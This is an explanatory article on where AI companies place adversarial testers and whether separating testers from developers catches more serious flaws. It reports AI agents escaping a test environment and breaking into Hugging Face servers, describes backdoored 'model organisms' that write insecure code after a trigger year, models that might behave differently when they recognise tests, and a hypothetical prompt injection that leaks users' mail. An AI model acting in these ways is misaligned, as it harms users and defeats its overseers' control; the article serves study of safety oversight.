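# How adversarial testing is organised, and whether testers should be separate from developers

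## What does it mean to separate finding failures from fixing them?

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers learn its weaknesses before an attacker finds them or they cause an accident. Testers of an AI model may try to talk it into giving dangerous instructions, hide commands in a document it will read, or set it a task that it can finish only by cheating. The testers form a red team, and the people who defend or repair the system form a blue team. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, uses "blue" for the owner of whatever the red team challenges. In an AI company, that owner is usually the development team, which builds the model or product and is responsible for its performance and release date.

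In routine evaluation, a company puts the same set of questions to each version of a model and compares the scores, which shows how the model usually performs. Adversarial testing instead uses a red team to search for failures and report each one as a finding, with evidence and a rating of how serious it is. If the red team reports nothing, this shows only that its members did not find a failure with the time and access they had.

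*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes auditing as a structured check of an organisation's behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. An auditor might check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, without attempting any attacks. Auditing and red teaming can overlap, since an auditor can also hire a red team.

Embedded testers belong to the development team or report to its head. Separate testers work for the same company but do not report through the development team. Outside testers work for another organisation, such as a government institute, a non-profit evaluator or a contractor.

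The question is whether separating the people who find failures from those who own the fixes improves the detection of serious problems. It is limited to serious problems because a competent tester can fill a long list with small faults. A serious problem is one that would change a release decision (the decision to put a model into use, inside the company or with the public) or cause grave harm. An escape is a serious problem that testing misses and that comes to light only after release. Brundage and colleagues give the simplest reason to expect separation to help, which is that people who took no part in building a system may find it easier to think like its attackers. They offer this as a plausible guess and cite no measurement.

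### Origins

Red teams come from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s, and AI companies later borrowed the practice from computer security. Independent software testing developed separately, for spacecraft and weapons. Engineers call it independent verification and validation, and it means that people other than the developers check that the software matches its specification and does its job. NASA set up its programme in 1993, after recommendations from the commission on the loss of the shuttle Challenger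 and from the National Research Council. The National Academies reported that the shuttle's programme office had been reluctant to continue such checks and doubted that the reduction in risk justified them.

### From failure to repair

Finding a flaw is one of several steps, or one of eight if the process is written out in full. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it, and then verify that the fix has not introduced a new problem. Without this follow-up, they argue, red teaming is just for show.

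1. Choose what to test. Someone decides which harms, tools, languages and model versions get attention, and for how long.
2. Find. Testers attack until something breaks, and keep enough evidence for others to reproduce it.
3. Rate severity: how much damage, how often, and how easily a stranger could repeat it.
4. Report the finding to someone, whether in a formal record or across a desk.
5. Assign a fix owner, the person or team that must repair the failure and bears the cost of doing so.
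6. Repair, by retraining the model, adding a filter or removing a feature. The company may also decide to live with the flaw.
7. Retest, preferably with variations on the original attack as well as the attack itself.
8. Decide on release.

A serious problem can go unnoticed at almost any of these steps. If nobody chooses to test a new feature, testers won't find its flaws. If a tester finds a grave flaw but someone then lowers its severity rating from "high" to "medium", the executive who decides on release may never hear of it. Choosing to live with a flaw can be reasonable, and Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies. For detection, it matters that the person making that choice knows what the tester knew.

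### What independence consists of

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a 1993 study of the Space Shuttle's software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Testers have technical independence if they took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools or at least check the ones they share with the developers. They have managerial independence if they sit outside the organisation that builds the software and choose for themselves what to test, how and when. They have financial independence if somebody outside development controls their budget, so that a late project cannot use it up.

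A team can have one kind of independence without the others. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its money for software checks. The National Academies considered the office managerially but not financially independent.

Testers inside an AI company are employees with careers there, so it helps to distinguish four aspects of their separation from developers. The first, and the visible one, is the reporting line. The second is pay and promotion, which usually follow the reporting line, though a tester with a separate boss may still hold shares that gain from a successful launch, or hope for a job on the development team next year. The third is who chooses what to test. The fourth is access to unreleased versions, the model without its filters, training records, and the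 engineers who can explain them. A tester who must ask the development team for each of these depends on that team, even if the tester reports to someone else.

Separation can also mean giving testers the right to report upwards or to publish. The National Academies recommend that testers present findings to developers and management at the same time, which gives developers no chance to soften them first. The umpires in the Japanese navy's war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942 lacked this protection. According to the Defense Science Board, the presiding admiral set aside their rulings when they went against the Japanese side, and many officers who doubted the plan kept quiet.

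In the last kind, testers don't have to fix the failures they find. This removes a reason to stop looking, since each report would otherwise add to their own workload. But testers who never repair anything may have little idea which repairs are possible.

Testers can be too far from developers as well as too close. The US Air Force told the National Academies that the further its independent testers sat from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to get back into development. The Defense Science Board saw some red teams fail because the bureaucracy captured them, and others because they had so little contact with the programme they challenged that people dismissed them as sideline critics. Its example of success is the US Navy's security programme for missile submarines, which began in the early 1970s. That team had steady funding, access to the details of the submarine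 programme and freedom to criticise. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management line who had the power to order corrections. The board credits these principles for the security programme's long life, though this is an experienced panel's judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

### One flaw under two organisation charts

A hypothetical company is three weeks from releasing a chatbot that can read and send its users' email. If a stranger sends a user a message containing a certain hidden instruction, the chatbot forwards the user's private mail to the stranger about one time in ten. Retraining the chatbot would fix this properly but take a month, while a filter against the known wording would take two days.

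Under the first chart, the tester is embedded in the development team. She reports to the head of development, who is responsible for the release date and writes her annual review. She hears over lunch that the email feature was added on Monday, gets the new version that afternoon, and finds the flaw that week. An engineer two desks away reproduces it within an hour. She thinks it should block the release. Her boss points out that the attack usually fails and that nobody outside knows the wording, and they agree to rate the flaw "medium". The team adds the filter, she confirms that it blocks the original message, and the chatbot ships. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, but the chief executive never learned that there was a decision to make, and a slightly different message still gets through.

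Under the second chart, the tester reports to a head of safety who has the same rank as the head of development, and only the chief executive can overrule his severity ratings. He rates the flaw "high", retests the filter with twenty new wordings, and gets eleven through. The company retrains the model and releases it a month late.

The second chart can also go wrong. Suppose the development team sends the separate testers a frozen copy of the model every fortnight, and the email feature was added just after the last copy was made. The testers are free to test and report as they see fit, but they don't have access to the version with that feature. They honestly report that they found nothing serious, and the flaw goes undetected.

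The two charts differ in who the tester's boss is, who sets the rating, and how quickly a new version arrives. If a company moves its testers and then catches more or fewer failures, the chart alone will not show which of these differences caused the change.

### The three lines model

Banks and most large listed companies already have a scheme for dividing such duties, called the three lines model. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 version, the first line delivers products and manages the risks that come with them. The second line supplies expertise, and monitors and challenges how the first line handles risk. Both belong to management. The third line, internal audit, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors.

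In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) applies this model to AI companies. Research leads and product managers form the first line, and an executive such as the chief technology officer has final responsibility. The risk, legal and compliance teams form the second. For the third, large technology companies could assign some of their existing auditors to AI, while smaller laboratories would have to create an audit function. Under this scheme, whoever is responsible for a fix is always in the first line, close to the risk, and the people who check the work do not take over the repair.

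However, the scheme does not assign red teaming to a single line. Schuett lists penetration testing (simulated break-ins) among the first line's tools, puts advice on how to attack safety filters in the second, and suggests that the third could engage a red team to check whether the other two missed anything. A company could therefore adopt the full scheme and still leave most adversarial testing with its developers.

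*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes a fuller case for the third line. Schuett uses "internal audit" narrowly, to mean a standing body, independent of senior management, that judges whether the company's handling of risk works. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. Schuett argues that the people who develop a model often run its evaluations too and, because they have strong incentives to release quickly, may play down worrying results, perhaps without noticing. Auditors could sit in on the discussion of results and challenge convenient readings. Schuett limits this point to checks made during training. Before release, a separate team may run held-out tests, which the developers have not seen and so cannot tune the model to pass.

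Schuett acknowledges three drawbacks: auditors slow things down, senior managers find informal ways to influence them, and few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, add that audits of the model become outdated fastest because new attacks keep appearing, while audits of decision rights and escalation paths stay useful longer. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. At the end of 2025, they found that outside assurance at AI companies consisted mostly of tests on particular models and security certificates, with little evidence that anyone was checking the governance around those models.

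Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although the model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said that their organisation followed it. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. That sample is small, and managers' perceptions of risk are a poor measure of how many serious problems were caught. Critics in banking have also complained of an access problem, in that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it.

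## Where do AI companies put their adversarial testers?

Large AI companies rarely keep all their adversarial testers in one place. Some work beside the engineers who train the models, some have their own department, and some come from outside organisations for a few weeks or months. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the makers of the strongest public models, all reorganised their internal testers during 2026. OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive whose title also includes research. Google moved a large team from its AI division to the department that deals with governments. Anthropic placed its Frontier Red Team in a new internal think tank.

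The table sorts the main in-house groups only by reporting line. The Microsoft and Meta rows describe 2025, and the others describe the position after the 2026 changes.

| Company | Inside group | What it examines | Whom it reports to | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe | The head of safety, who reports to the vice president of research and safety | Embedded in research |
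| Google | AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Risks and security threats in new models | The global affairs department | Separate |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | What the newest models can do | The head of public benefit | Separate |
| Anthropic | Alignment Stress-Testing team | The company's own arguments that a model is safe | Unclear | Separate by duty |
| Microsoft | AI Red Team | Models and products from across the company | A central organisation, outside the product teams | Separate |
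| Meta | Product teams, using a partly automated review | Risks of their own new features | Their own product managers | Embedded |

### OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. She had been a vice president of research and the head of alignment, the work of getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Jain replaced Johannes Heidecke, who left after two years in the post, which had included the tests for dangerous capabilities. Chen said the change was for coordination, because OpenAI was training and releasing models faster than before.

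OpenAI has placed safety under a research lead for the second time in under two years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics object that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately.

Jain's testers, who have their own head, count as embedded if the development team means the whole research organisation, but not if it means only the people who train one particular model. The wider definition seems better here, because a tester's incentives depend a good deal on the first manager above them who loses something when a model ships late. For OpenAI's testers, that manager is probably now Glaese, two levels above the people who lead the testing.

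A sharper dispute concerns the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and handed its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, retold the newspaper's report and added OpenAI's reply a day later. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

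Both sides accept that different people lead different subjects, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. The division by subject predates the dispute. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* listed the same three subjects as its tracked categories, the areas where the company had mature tests and safeguards. That month, a spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that several teams shared the preparedness work, while an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, handled its governance.

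OpenAI kept the post of Head of Preparedness after that earlier dispersal, but its holder changed often. Aleksander Mądry lost the post in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave it up in the spring of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill it (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). The August statement that Constantin quotes names Jain but doesn't mention a head of Preparedness.

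Constantin complains that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. This could make some dangers harder to detect, because risks can combine. If a new model is fairly good at both breaking into computers and speeding up AI research, the cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead might each rate it acceptable on their own scale, even though a model that can do both deserves more concern than either rating suggests. Jain is in a position to notice, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety systems. To judge the change, it would be more useful to know whether anyone below her has the job of comparing across subjects than whether the testers still count as a team.

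Several other people who held safety posts have also left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the summer's departures, including that of Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI also closed three groups whose work included safety: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. These groups were not red teams. Superalignment, for example, worked mainly on how to control AI systems more capable than people, rather than on finding faults in the next release.

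Some of OpenAI's testers are now AI models. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company cut its frontier training systems off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models continually attack this containment by trying to reach the internet, get past security boundaries, and contact other agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI trained these models, and its staff choose what they attack and read what they find. The models can therefore be no more independent than the people who run them, although the usual concerns about a tester's career and shares don't apply. A model may also share a blind spot with the model it is testing.

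### Google

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI division, DeepMind, became DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, became DeepMind's senior vice president, as AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, which cites the Financial Times, Kavukcuoglu runs the AI unit and the development of Gemini 4, Google's main model, and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Any tester who stayed inside DeepMind would therefore ultimately report to the person responsible for delivering Gemini.

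A few weeks later, Google moved a large group out of that line. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for the global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists reduced access as another fear. A responsibility team normally does policy and review work as well as testing, so probably only some of its members attack models.

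The move further separated the team's reporting line from the developers', but people worried about its independence because developers are not the only people in a company with a reason to dislike a finding. A global affairs department loses little if Gemini ships a month late, but it has to defend Google's models to ministers and legislators, and a written record of a grave flaw makes that job harder. A tester there escapes the pressure of the release date but may be pressed to keep embarrassing results vague or out of writing.

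The worry about access is common when testers move away from developers. If Google gives the team a standing right to unreleased models, training records and engineers' time, the distance may do little harm. These fears were predictions people made before the move took effect, and by December only about three months had passed since the move.

### Anthropic

Anthropic runs embedded, separate and outside testing at the same time, and it has said more than most companies about how it combines the three.

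In March 2026, Anthropic founded the Anthropic Institute with about 30 people from its Frontier Red Team and two other research groups, which study AI's effects on society and on the economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that Jack Clark, a company co-founder whose new title is head of public benefit, leads the institute. The institute is supposed to inform policy and to report candidly on what its staff learn. Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* quotes the company as saying that the institute's main advantage is access to information that only the builders of frontier models have.

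Anthropic's arrangement resembles Google's in that both companies have put people who look for risks next to people who speak to the public and to governments. Anthropic also announced an office in Washington at about the same time. The stated purpose differs, though, because the job of Anthropic's red team includes publishing. If the developers are slow to act on a finding, the team can publish it, although the team still works for Anthropic, which presumably decides what is safe to publish.

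A second group, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, attacks something less tangible than a model. Its mandate is to red-team the company's alignment methods and evaluations, which in practice means looking for the point at which an argument for safety fails. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's head explains the procedure under an earlier version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk:

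1. Staff test a new model and write a capabilities report on what it can do.
2. If the results call for protections, staff build them and write a safeguards report on why they are good enough.
3. The Stress-Testing team reads both reports, looks for holes and gives its opinion.
4. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do with the model.

The head calls the people in the first two steps the first line of defence and his own team the second, which is close to the division of duties in the three lines model. The first line at Anthropic therefore includes both the people who run the evaluations and those who build the protections. If a report cites good behaviour in a thousand tests as evidence that a model is honest, a second-line reviewer can ask whether a model that recognised the tests would have behaved any differently.

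The team's researchers also deliberately train models with hidden faults, then check whether the company's methods find or remove the faults. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. In their best-known case, the models wrote secure code until they believed that a certain year had come, and the usual safety training failed to remove the fault. The second line can therefore test whether a safeguard would have caught a fault they know is there, which reviewers of documents usually cannot do.

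The talk describes the team's duties but not its reporting line, so calling the team separate is based only on those duties. The team also does its own safety research, and its members presumably share a field and a job market with the colleagues whose work they criticise.

In one published case, Anthropic had both the team and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, review a risk assessment it had written of its own models. Both groups saw evidence that the published text left out, and each wrote a review. They endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Anthropic says the work led it to revise its threat models substantially. The case is decent evidence that both kinds of reviewer can change a document, but weaker evidence that the estimate was right, because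 both groups took part in several rounds of revision and were partly judging their own suggestions by the end.

Anthropic also tests its safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) combines internal red-teaming with bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. The policy sets internal testers the unusual goal of becoming better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined. Since this is still a goal, Anthropic apparently expects outsiders to find flaws that its own staff miss.

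### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft has had a central AI Red Team since 2018. The team attacks models and products from across the company and passes its findings to the people who build them. By January 2025 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products. According to Microsoft's 2024 account of the safety training of Phi-3, a family of small language models, the red team attacked a version of the model, the developers retrained it on new data made from the failures, and the process repeated. The testers and developers were separate groups, but the repeated rounds let the testers see which repairs worked. A central team cannot attack everything a company of that size makes, and in 2024 Microsoft also released its attack software, PyRIT, so that other engineers could run automated attacks themselves.

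By contrast, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews, which assess whether a new feature could harm users or their privacy, according to internal documents NPR reported on in May 2025. Previously, human reviewers had to approve changes before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an immediate decision with a list of requirements, and confirm for itself that it had met them. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. A risk review is not adversarial testing, since nobody has to attack anything, but it often determines which features get a closer look. Under this plan, the first description of the risk would come from the team that wants to launch the feature.

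### Outside testers who work on the premises

Until recently, outside testers usually got access to an AI model and a deadline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), its testers signed confidentiality agreements and needed the company's approval before they published. OpenAI offered all of them payment, which some declined, and no payment depended on the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whole companies instead of single releases. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. The developers still approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

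The Hugging Face break-in sped up the move to bring in outside testers. On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The companies call these evaluators "embedded" because they work in the building. They are still outside testers, since another organisation employs them and the development team doesn't review their performance.

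Among Anthropic's outside testers, METR is the most embedded. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a more limited role: it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

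Anthropic has also brought in Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to evaluate and red-team its models. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence should mean. Their minimum standard would allow an ordinary fee, but it excludes evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or that accept payment tied to their findings. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics also question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

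OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research asks whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
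- Transluce examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, rather as the Stress-Testing team does at Anthropic.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role is hard to classify because its staff belong to another company but help OpenAI's development team debug its models, as embedded testers do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and may talk only to some of its staff, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls this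 a first phase, so the terms may widen.

On 3 December the White House said that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had promised to monitor the safety of their models by engaging outside auditors before the end of the month and setting up internal teams. The statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), does not specify where in each company the internal teams will sit.

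### Who has authority

An organisation chart doesn't show who listens to a finding or who can act on it. Anthropic's second line gives an opinion, and two officials then decide whether to follow it. OpenAI's safety determinations may go to the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of its parent foundation's board. In November OpenAI said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This counts somewhat against critics who expected the July merger to weaken the safety teams' power to delay a product. But the company was under heavy public pressure after the break-in, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean its testers could have forced one when the pressure was lower.

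Former OpenAI employees disagree about how it treats people who raise problems. David Robinson, who led its work on safety transparency, left in the autumn and wrote that the company fixes dangers only after they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

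OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denies that the firings were linked to raising safety concerns and refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. The company gave few details, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right. The dispute shows how much an inside tester who works with outside evaluators depends on the employer's view of what may be shared. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he added that talking to METR was his job.

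## Why is adversarial testing often folded into development teams?

Mark Chen justified OpenAI's July 2026 merger in a memo by saying that faster training and shorter release cycles made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement to Wired, which PYMNTS reprinted, he gave the further reason that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

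Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety and responsibility staff across the company, and that the companies all defended this as better than isolating the work. Google has since done the opposite with the large team it moved to global affairs.

The Next Web reported that critics of the merger fear a loss of independence, and Gizmodo gave two possible explanations for OpenAI's motives. The more generous is that a young industry is still learning where in the process its safety checks belong, so the teams keep moving. The other is that OpenAI is cutting safety checks to ship faster and came up with a justification afterwards, though Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence for this. These could both be partly true, since a manager can sincerely want testers involved earlier and also welcome fewer delays. Outsiders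 can't determine Chen's motives, but for each reason given for embedding testers, they can ask whether acting on it would help testers find serious problems and whether it requires testers to report to the developers.

### Early access and cheaper repairs

The best argument for embedding testers in development teams is that they see a model while its developers can still change it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who work on or close to red teaming for generative AI. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a problem in the basic design means expensive rework and a missed release date, so managers resist such findings. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, before the company has spent most of its money on one design.

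Microsoft's software researchers also consider the bugs that reach customers to be the expensive ones. Making flaws easier to repair probably helps with detection, though the two are different. Someone responsible for fixing a flaw has little reason to argue about its severity rating if the repair takes only an afternoon.

Training an AI model can itself be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of a test environment, so a check timed for a public launch could easily have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Testers who first see a model in the week before its launch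 can't contribute to the earlier reviews.

All of this is an argument for early access, but a separate team could have that too if the company gave it each saved copy of a model during training. It would find it harder to get Chen's "more direct role" in decisions, because people hear about their own department's meetings but have to ask about everyone else's. Embedding is an easy way to get early access, and perhaps the most reliable one in a badly organised company. Somebody still has to test the finished model again, whoever they report to, because a fault may appear only after further training.

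### Short release cycles

If a company releases a new version every few weeks and its separate testers need two weeks to examine each one, their findings will often concern a version that users no longer have. Testers embedded in the development team can keep up with releases, which helps them find flaws. The benefit is limited, though, because they also work to the developers' deadline and may have only days for an attack that needs a month.

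David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the deadlines themselves are the problem. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wrote that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Four months after Chen's memo, the company also said that its new evidence requirements were slowing its releases. That is to its credit, but it makes short cycles a weaker reason for the merger, because a company that can move its release dates can also move them to give a separate team time to work.

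### Microsoft's merger of testers and developers

Software companies faced this problem long before AI companies did. Microsoft employed "software development engineers in test", programmers who wrote tests and testing tools but generally no product code. Gergely Orosz recalls in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* that until about 2014 the company commonly had one of these testers for every two developers. His Skype team had twelve developers, six testers and a test lead.

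Orosz remembers a lot of friction between developers and testers. A developer would hand a finished feature to a tester, who found a bug and sent it back the next day. The developer fixed it a few days later, and the tester found another. Developers had not planned time for these repairs, and the two groups argued about whether some bugs needed fixing at all. In 2014 he joined a team that wanted to release Skype's web version every day. Its managers quietly dropped the distinction between developers and testers, so everybody wrote product code and tested their own work. He found the team much more productive. A former tester he paired with was also very good at pointing out cases he had missed. The merged team therefore still benefited from people who had learned to look for faults in a separate testing role, and it is unclear how new people would learn that skill without one.

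Microsoft formally retired the role in mid-2014. In July it announced 18,000 layoffs, its largest round until then, which included many tester jobs. It is therefore hard to separate the engineering reasons for the merger from the savings in wages.

In the blog post *Don't Call My Baby Ugly*, a manager in Microsoft's IT department responded to engineers who were worried about having to test their own code, which the old rule had forbidden. They asked whether more bugs would slip through, how they would know when they had tested enough, and how anyone could judge their own work objectively. The manager's answer to the first two questions was "flighting", which means releasing a feature to the team, then to beta users, then to everyone, while measuring how it behaves and keeping a switch to turn it off. Customers therefore do part of the testing, and some of them will encounter bugs. The manager's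 answer to the third question was weaker, since it only told engineers to ask themselves what their tester would have found wrong.

Brian Harry, a Microsoft vice president, gave a fuller account of the results in Microsoft's *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017). Under the old system, a full test run for VSTS, an online service for software developers, took most of a day. Staff then spent hours sorting out false alarms, and days or weeks repairing tests that ordinary product changes had broken. Developers had little motivation to write code that was easy to test. Around 2015 the group merged its developers and testers and began replacing tens of thousands of old tests with smaller, faster ones. The work took more than two years, and Harry wrote that he would hate to calculate the cost. He acknowledged that the old model had advantages, including a clear budget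 for testing and a career path for people good at it.

Harry reported that the group was starting to see better quality, agility and job satisfaction, but he did not publish how many serious faults reached customers before and after the group merged the tester and developer roles. The group also rewrote its tests and adopted staged releases in the same period, so even those counts would not isolate the effect of the merger. By 2017 it was running about 45,300 tests some 450 times a day. The volume of testing is weak evidence of how many faults reached customers, since Microsoft's researchers found that the share of code covered by tests was not the best predictor of failures after release.

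Some of the former testers liked the new arrangement. Microsoft's *Not a tester any more* describes sitting with the engineers who used the team's tools and solving their problems in hours instead of days or weeks. Its writer also no longer signed anything off. That may be a relief to a tester, but it removes a point at which someone other than the author of the code can say the code isn't ready.

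Microsoft made only part of this change with Windows. *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) says the company gave basic functional testing to its developers but kept other teams to check the system from end to end. Calls and chats to customer support fell over three years while the number of machines rose. But Microsoft published these figures on the day it re-released its October 2018 update, which it had paused because of what it called a small but serious issue. The post also said Microsoft was still trying to get better at detecting high-impact problems that affect few machines and produce only weak signals. The number of support calls is a poor measure of such problems, which are the ones that matter most for adversarial testing.

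A former Microsoft employee blamed the loss of in-house testers for an increase in update bugs, according to gHacks' *Former Microsoft Employee explains why bugs in Windows updates increased*. A writer on HackerNoon objected to judging a vast process by a few notorious bugs, comparing this to proving global warming from the temperature in Death Valley. The objection seems fair, but the support figures aren't much better evidence about rare faults, so the precedent doesn't show whether the merger let more or fewer serious bugs reach users.

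Microsoft's example also transfers poorly to adversarial testing. Its testers mostly checked that features worked, and flighting (releasing a feature to a limited group of users first) catches faults that appear in ordinary use and can be undone. The hypothetical email chatbot that is vulnerable to hidden instructions could work perfectly for thousands of beta users if none of them attacked it. If an attacker later used it to steal mail, switching off the feature wouldn't undo the theft.

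### Expertise, secrecy and cost

Few people can attack a frontier model well, and many of them would also be useful in building it. Subject knowledge alone is often not enough. An engineer on a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that the psychologists who helped guide its training did not understand how generative AI works. Their standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot delivered them. At Microsoft, Orosz saw testers work for months on a testing system that was running two weeks after experienced developers joined. He also says that some developers looked down on testing, and that testers knew they could do better by switching jobs.

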